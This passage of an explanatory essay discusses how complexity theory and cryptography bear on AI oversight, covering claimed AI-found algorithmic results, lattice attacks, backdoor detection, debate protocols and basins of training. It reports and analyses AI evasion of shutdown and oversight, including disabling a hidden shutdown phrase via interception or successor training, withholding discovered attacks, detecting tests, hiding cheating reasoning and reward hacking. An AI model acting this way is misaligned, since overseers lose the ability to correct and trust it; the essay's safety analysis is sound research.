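The new bound is much worse than that of the older algorithms at this size. Even with a constant of 1, it would overtake them only for formulas with more than 2⁵⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. (For formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n, the bound improves to 2^(O(n/√(log n))).)

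The true constants are far larger than 1. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improves Anthropic's method but estimates that the improved version would still need about 2^8,600,000,000 variables to beat the best earlier algorithms on general 3SAT. He also proves that, in his model of the running time, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat them below about 2^6000 variables, however well it is tuned.

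### What survives

The new algorithms are far from refuting P ≠ NP. An algorithm that showed P = NP would have to reduce the exponent of the running time from n to a constant multiple of log n, while the new algorithms reduce it only by a slowly growing factor.

An older conjecture also survives. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Brunner and colleagues show is equivalent to the following: for every constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in

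$$2^{\,n^{1-\varepsilon}}$$

steps. To refute it, an algorithm must divide the exponent by some fixed power of n. Suppose ε is 0.1 and n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The required factor is then 2¹⁰⁰, while the new algorithms, with a constant of 1, divide the exponent by only about 3.2.

Brunner and colleagues recommend going back to SH, because most results derived from ETH still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that deciding whether a planar map of n points has a round trip that visits every point exactly once takes at least about 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c. SH still rules out an algorithm that takes only 2^(n^0.49) steps.

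Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the new algorithms to every problem with checkable solutions. If guessing and checking a solution takes t steps, a deterministic computer can solve the problem in 2^(O(t/√(log t))) steps. Inverting a one-way function is one such problem, since anyone can check a guessed input by computing its output. But t includes that whole computation, and evaluating SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs, takes more than 100,000 elementary operations. With t = 100,000 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the formula gives about 2^24,500 steps, while trying random inputs needs only about 2^256.

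The new algorithms don't undermine Hirahara's route to average-case hardness either. That route requires only that some problem in the polynomial hierarchy takes more than 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. The new general bound is larger than this, at 2^(O(n/√(log n))), even for problems whose solutions take only n steps to check.

### Other results from October

Aaronson's posts describe several more results about computation that would each have been a landmark in an ordinary year, but none of them changes which world we appear to live in.

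Two concern problems already in P. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as 3, 5 and −8. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network. Researchers had conjectured for decades that the exponents of 2 and 3 in the standard running times were the best possible. Using an idea from an Anthropic model, Josh Alman and Virginia Williams reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. With a million numbers, and ignoring constants, this makes 3SUM faster by

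$$1{,}000{,}000^{\,0.0008}\approx 1.011,$$

or about 1%. Impagliazzo's worlds don't distinguish between n² and n^1.9992, because both are polynomial.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved, concerns systems of equations of the form x − y = b, with all numbers taken modulo a large prime. It states that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The task is easy if P = NP and hard in the worst case if P ≠ NP, so the theorem alone does not establish how hard it is.

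L = BPL, another of OpenAI's results, means that random choices do not let computers with very little memory solve any additional problems. Given an input of a million symbols, such a computer can keep track of only a handful of positions. Everything these computers can solve was already known to be in P, so no assumption about NP or cryptography depends on this result.

### A new attack on structured lattices

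Cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's October release. Aaronson wrote that the companies had begun discreetly testing whether their models could break important cryptographic systems. On 16 November, Anthropic gave its results on lattices to several outside cryptographers. They published their verdict on 30 November in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

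A lattice is the set of points you get by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The corners of the squares on graph paper are a simple example. Lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding a very short vector in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions. Describing an ordinary lattice in 256 dimensions takes 256 vectors of 256 numbers each. In a structured lattice, one vector can determine the rest. For example, each vector might shift the previous one right by a place and change the sign of the number that wraps around, so (3, 1, 4, 2) is followed by (−2, 3, 1, 4) and then (−4, −2, 3, 1). This structure makes keys much shorter but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

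NIST's standards for cryptography that should resist quantum computers include ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both combine k structured blocks of size n. Anthropic's algorithm, which needs a quantum computer, attacks problems of this kind in time

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

For a fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, or slightly more than polynomial. Ignoring constants and the dependence on k, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the running time only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. With the best earlier attacks, doubling n would roughly double the exponent.

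The same rough formula gives 2⁶⁴ for n = 256, the block size in both standards, but the attack would actually need vastly more operations. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, so the attack is much slower than older ones that are already impractical. The standards also increase security by adding blocks instead of enlarging them, and the attack gains an advantage only as the blocks grow. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use these standards to do nothing for now. Web browsers, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM.

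CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether an improvement would threaten the standards. It recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Other researchers have used the refutation of ETH to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

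Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The protocol that checks an AI's use of a low-degree oracle relies on unstructured random vectors, so the new attack does not affect it.

### The joint statement of 5 December

Rumours of more serious findings had circulated for weeks. Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that partly confirmed this. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

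The statement says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the same algorithms would not remove them. It also says they pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Both plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

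Overseers outside the two companies therefore can't tell exactly which assumptions to drop. But NIST's post-quantum standards include a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, so if the findings leave all these standards intact, at least one practical candidate for a one-way function remains.

### Losing one candidate and losing them all

An efficient factoring algorithm would show that multiplication is not one-way, but one-way functions could still exist, because lattice problems, noisy equations and hash functions would remain as candidates. We would be in Pessiland or one of the worlds below it only if an attacker could invert every efficiently computable function on typical outputs.

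One-way functions exist if and only if one particular, explicitly known function is one-way. Leonid Levin described a universal function that reads the start of its input as a program and the rest as data, runs the program on the data for a limited time, and returns the program and its output. If any one-way function exists, some program of fixed length computes it, and a noticeable share of random inputs start with that program. The universal function is therefore hard to invert on a noticeable share of inputs, and a standard construction turns it into a fully one-way function. The resulting function is far too inefficient to use in practice.

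An overseer can apply the same idea in practice by combining candidates. Suppose an AI must commit to its record with two unrelated hash functions, so that each entry in the hash tree contains both values. To change the record later, the AI needs two strings that collide under both functions at once. The commitment is therefore secure as long as either function is collision-resistant, though the hashes are twice as long.

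The choice is much narrower for public-key encryption. The known systems come from a few families of problems, chiefly factoring and its relatives, lattices, and error-correcting codes. If all of these turned out to be easy, we would have no evidence left that we live in Cryptomania, but Minicrypt would be as plausible as before. An overseer could still sign instructions and watermark text with a secret key.

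### Ranking the assumptions

Assumption A is weaker than assumption B if B implies A but A is not known to imply B. Weaker assumptions are safer to rely on. The table lists the assumptions behind the main oversight schemes, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Interactive proofs, debate, self-correction | None |
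| P ≠ NP | No scheme by itself | None |
| NP is hard on average | Flaws that neither side can find | None |
| One-way functions exist | Signatures, undetectable watermarks | None, though some candidates may have weakened |
| Collision-resistant hashing exists | Hash-tree arguments, signed oracle answers | None known |
| Learning parity with noise is hard | Watermarks that survive many edits | None known |
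| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | The low-degree oracle protocol, some backdoors | Slightly stronger evidence in favour |
| Factoring is hard | Aaronson's example about training records | Unknown |
| Obfuscation and one-way functions both exist | Backdoors that no efficient defender can recognise | Unknown |

The lower part of the table is not a strict order. For example, nobody knows whether the hardness of lattice problems implies the hardness of factoring, or the reverse. Obfuscation comes last because its first construction from well-studied assumptions, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai in 2020, is guaranteed to be secure only if several of them hold at once, including one about elliptic curves and one about noisy equations.

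Assuming that some secure scheme exists is safer than assuming that a particular problem is hard. For example, collision-resistant hashing could exist even if someone breaks every hash function now in use. But an overseer has to run a specific function, so in practice it always relies on a particular problem being hard. The table omits ETH because none of these schemes needs it.

Some of the assumptions make oversight harder if they hold. If the obfuscation assumption failed, defenders might be able to recognise backdoors in general circuits. An efficient attack on unstructured lattices would break the low-degree protocol, but it could also remove the advantage a dishonest trainer gets from a lattice-based backdoor.

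### Betting on problems that AIs attack

A bank that uses cryptography assumes that no criminal has found an attack unknown to the experts. That assumption is riskier for an overseer using cryptography against an advanced AI, because the AI may be better at finding attacks than any expert who has tested the system. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's October model solved about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company gave it. Fifty years of failed human attempts to solve a problem are therefore weaker evidence that it is hard than they used to be. The conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths had withstood human efforts for that long.

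The refuted conjectures made unusually precise claims. The conjecture about 3SUM would fail if anyone lowered the exponent 2 by a fixed amount, however small, and ETH would fail if the exponent became a fraction of n that shrank to zero, however slowly. Cryptography only needs attacks to take more than polynomial time, and an overseer can respond to modestly faster attacks by using longer keys. The attack on structured lattices is more worrying because it runs in almost polynomial time.

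AIs can also provide better evidence for an assumption. The joint statement argues that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and a problem that withstands a strong model's attacks has passed a harder test than one that only people have tried. But as with bug reports, the overseer can check an attack the model reports, but not a claim that it found none. A model might keep an attack secret so that people keep relying on the broken system.

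A hash-tree commitment only has to hold until the AI has answered the overseer's questions. If someone breaks the hash function a year later, the AI cannot change what it committed to, so the overseer's verdict still stands. Encryption has to hold for as long as the data must stay secret, because an eavesdropper can store the encrypted data and decrypt them years later. The shorter window does not protect the overseer if the AI already knew the attack when it made the commitment. For the most important decisions, an overseer may therefore prefer proofs with statistical soundness, which take more computation to check but do not depend on what the AI has discovered.

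## Whether these theorems apply to trained models

Even theorems that need no hardness assumption are about idealised objects, such as programs of unlimited size, claims with an exact meaning and judges whose errors follow a simple rule. Trained networks and human overseers differ from these in ways that could make the theorems irrelevant.

### Models have a fixed size

Complexity classes describe how running time grows with the length of the input, so a theorem that rules out efficient algorithms can't be about a single network. The question of whether any input makes a particular network misbehave has one answer, yes or no. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly and instantly, even if nobody knows which one.

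Cryptographers address this by counting steps at the sizes people use. Suppose a network misbehaves only when it reads a secret 128-bit password, and its weights contain only the password's hash. An overseer who tries 10¹⁸ passwords per second needs about ten trillion years to try them all. Computing a hash is trivial for a model with a trillion parameters, so fixed sizes don't help an overseer against this kind of hiding.

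Constant factors are a bigger problem for theorems that give an overseer a guarantee, because they can be enormous. The debate protocol for cases where people's answers vary may need 20 million human answers. An algorithm could also refute ETH without saving time on any formula small enough to write down.

Irving, who left AISI in 2026 and co-founded a non-profit called Resolution, defends such theorems as models of systems that don't exist yet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), he points out that size also limits experiments on current models. Two models arguing back and forth stop reasoning coherently after a few turns, while people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a debate that takes 20 steps to reach the disputed fact. Human intelligence also stays about the same while AI systems improve, and a theorem about growth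 can describe what happens as the gap between them widens.

Resolution aims for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which state that a training method will make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if quantities like training time and data are large enough. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), these guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the organisation doesn't plan to prove any for them. Instead, it wants to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It accepts that its theories will be toy models, so experiments could always add confidence to a proof.

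### Does training produce hard structures by itself?

The proofs that overseers cannot find something in a program usually involve an attacker who builds a cryptographic function into it. Ordinary training has no such attacker. It improves a network in small steps, and a partly built hash function is no more useful than none, so there is no obvious way for training to produce a complete one.

Recent work has weakened the related objection that undetectable backdoors only work in contrived networks. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) attacked two standard kinds of image classifier, ResNets and Vision Transformers, trained on ordinary datasets. Their attack uses directions that already exist in the network's internal representations, so it doesn't need to add foreign structure. It had a high success rate and barely reduced accuracy on clean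 images. None of the defences they tried could neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem also covers a large class of deep networks. But in both cases somebody plants the backdoor, so neither result shows that honest training would create one.

Obfuscated arguments are better evidence that hardness can arise without a cryptographer designing it. The people in Barnes and Christiano's debates were only trying to win, yet they came up with false arguments whose flaws neither side could find. Training that rewards a model for winning might also produce such arguments. Nobody knows how often this happens because, as Irving wrote in a comment on the Alignment Forum, later experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

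The board game Pentago, which Irving solved by computer, may be another example. He told 80,000 Hours that fairly small networks he had trained to predict the results for opening positions did worse than he had expected. Although nobody designed Pentago to hide anything, much of the game may consist of calculation that follows no simpler pattern. A larger network might still find such a pattern. The no-coincidence conjecture formalises the question of whether this kind of opacity can also explain very unlikely behaviour.

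Sometimes the overseer wants to build in a cryptographic structure. Aaronson suggests hiding a shutdown phrase in a model's weights so well that even the model couldn't find it. However, an AI might be able to disable the failsafe without finding it, either by running inside a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command or by training a successor that lacks the phrase. Aaronson also reports that Gunn, Christ and Vafa have found technical issues in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, and he thinks the matter needs more work.

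### Small circuits that call heuristic functions

Researchers may one day understand a network's overall plan without understanding all its parts. AISI proposes to model this as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. For example, a network might refuse a request if it looks dangerous and the person making it looks untrustworthy. The circuit is a single "and" gate, and the two judgments are heuristic functions that nobody can interpret. Complexity theorists have used similar models to study statistical fairness and differential privacy, which protects individuals in published data.

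AISI observes that most encryption techniques need large circuits, and asks whether backdoors would still be hard to detect in this model. A circuit with 30 two-input gates can depend on at most 31 yes-or-no judgments. An overseer can try all 2³¹ combinations, about two billion, and list those that lead to a harmful action, so a circuit this small can't use cryptography to hide a backdoor.

But the overseer also needs to know whether any real input produces one of the listed combinations. The heuristic functions may be large networks, and an attacker could hide a hash function in one of them. So whether detection stays hard depends on what the overseer can safely assume about the heuristics. AISI lists this question as open.

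AISI hopes the model will help with a problem described in *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025). An AI behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, and in some sense it knows this. The task is to find the bad context. Like any bad input, it is easy to confirm once found.

The AI might know that a bad context exists without being able to construct it. For example, it might plan to misbehave once it sees a message with a digital signature that it cannot forge. According to the post, such cases may be out of reach, but solving the others should remove much of the risk.

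### Stating what has to be verified

IP = PSPACE and similar theorems apply only to claims that someone has stated mathematically. Aaronson asks how anyone would formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suspects that formalising it is about 90% of the problem.

The claim "No input makes this model produce harmful text" is probably false for every current language model, although it looks precise and is a coNP claim, like the claim that no input crashes a program. A reader's comment on *Eliciting bad contexts* cites an estimate that anyone who controls the internal vector for a single input position can dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a 50% success rate. A useful condition would have to exclude inputs contrived to force a bad output, and the post says that defining this exception is subtle.

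Debate avoids the need to define a good plan by asking people to judge small questions. A plan then counts as good if it would pass a computation that consults human judgment at every step. But under this standard a debater can still choose among true arguments, as Holland and colleagues showed with their bridge example.

One way to limit this freedom is to accept only answers whose text has a particular hash value, but AISI points out that a model could reword its answer until the hash matches. With a 20-bit hash, this takes about a million attempts. The restriction would have to apply to the substance of the answer, which again requires a formal description of that substance.

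Another approach is to seek a weaker guarantee. The theorems about prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing when debate cannot establish an answer, so AISI would like to guarantee honesty in such cases. It suggests calling a model honest if no small circuit with access to the model's heuristics can distinguish the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A model would pass this test if misleading evidence led it to a wrong answer, but not if its own heuristics showed that the answer was wrong.

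The standard theorems of learning theory assume that a model will face the same distribution of inputs in use as in training. Aaronson expects any AI that a reputable company releases to have given all the right answers in testing, possibly because it detected that it was being tested. Predicting what it will do later requires theorems about inputs unlike those in training, and he notes that few such theorems exist.

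### Judges who make the same mistakes

When a person acts as the oracle, the theorems require some limit on that person's errors. Holland and colleagues, for example, assume that all answers are independent, even repeated answers to the same question.

Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time. If 15 judges make independent errors, their majority is wrong about once in 30,000 questions. If they all share the same misconceptions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and asking 1,500 judges wouldn't help. AISI thinks real human biases are closer to the second case.

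Experiments on oversight may have hidden this problem. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight protocols were effective, and found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Training can also make errors harder to see. Suppose a model's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and each round of review catches 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. After two rounds, about one obvious error and eight subtle ones remain. If training rewards whatever passes review, the model will learn to make more of the errors that reviewers miss.

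Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe this effect in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to do alignment research. It can happen even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. Agents that share weights and training data may also make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

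If people are wrong about the questions in the full computation that a debate replaces, even a perfect debate gives the same wrong answer as that computation would, so a better protocol alone can't solve this problem.

Irving suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may change the human answers to any set of questions up to this fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such change.

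Suppose people have judged 99 studies of a drug, Alice claims that most are positive, and ε is 10%, so Bob can change up to nine of the judgments. If people judged 66 studies positive, at least 57 remain positive and Alice still wins. If they judged only 55 positive, Bob can reverse six and overturn the majority.

The difficulty is choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure ε. If people are wrong about 1% of everyday questions, skilled debaters might steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers could avoid this by collecting the questions that trained debaters ask and measuring ε on those. But the developers would then have to assume that people are reliable on questions that may be very strange.

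In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could spend more time on a sample of the questions. Another was that developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This second method sets ε at about the highest value that still allows useful progress, which may not be the value that safety requires.

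Li and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that further progress on debate requires theorists to stop treating human judgment as a black box. Research on when and how people err could supply more specific assumptions and might also show which questions a debate should avoid.

### Adversaria and Basinland

How much these objections matter depends partly on whether anything is trying to defeat the overseer. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes two extreme possibilities, which Irving calls Adversaria and Basinland.

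In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and use push capable systems to exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak point in the defences can be fatal. Partial solutions are dangerous because they create a false sense of safety.

In Basinland, training has several basins of attraction, which are regions of behaviour that a system tends to move further into once it is close enough. If developers get a model near a good basin, automated methods and other AIs can bring it the rest of the way, and several partial solutions together may be enough to align it.

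A simple calculation shows why basins matter. Suppose each generation of models helps train the next, and 5% of the first generation's behaviour is bad. After ten generations, the share is about 0.5% if each generation has 0.8 times as much bad behaviour as the one before, and about 31% if each has 1.2 times as much. In the first case, the share falls even though the overseer misses some errors.

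Worst-case hardness matters most in Adversaria, where a system with enough computing power can search for the rare programs that defeat a checker. Impossibility theorems about deliberate attackers apply fairly directly there, because the AI or the training process acts as the attacker.

In Basinland, the flaws are accidents, so rare hard cases are unlikely to come up, and Heuristica would be almost as good for an overseer as Algorithmica. Average-case hardness would still matter. If ordinary training produces systems that often make arguments nobody can check, as the human debaters did, the overseer has a problem even without deliberate deception.

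How people train AI may help determine which world they are in. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained to beat one weak opponent learns bad habits and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy a fixed overseer may learn to exploit the overseer's weaknesses, even if it had no tendency to do so at first.

### Evidence about which world we are in

Some experiments on trained models favour Basinland. *Thousand-dimensional structure* (Africa and Irving, 2026) surveys research in which a small change to one behaviour affects many others. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues added a little training for traits such as honesty, and results improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests unlike the training tasks. If about a thousand numbers describe most of a model's character, developers have a much easier task than if they had to control a trillion weights separately.

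The same connections can spread bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code could become broadly misaligned. Africa and Irving also worry that correcting behaviour in a thousand known dimensions could push the problem into others that nobody is monitoring. Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, and it learned to hide the reasoning but kept cheating, as one would expect in Adversaria.

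Irving regards reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted, as evidence that developers don't understand training well enough. Developers have tried hard to eliminate it, but deployed models still do it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026) adds that current safety techniques might all fail at the same time for the same reasons. That would undermine the hope that partial solutions can make up for one another's weaknesses.

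None of this evidence comes from systems that are better than people at nearly everything. Irving says that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how such systems would behave. Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew, while Irving expected a sudden change around human level, for better or worse. Irving distrusts this kind of generalisation partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

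Irving proposes studying the question with small models whose training can end in either a good basin or a bad one. Researchers would save perhaps a thousand versions of a model during training and map the points where its path can branch. They could then test which training methods lead to the good basin, and whether warning signs appear before a branch. The map could show developers where in training to look more closely, though it would not prove that larger models behave the same way.
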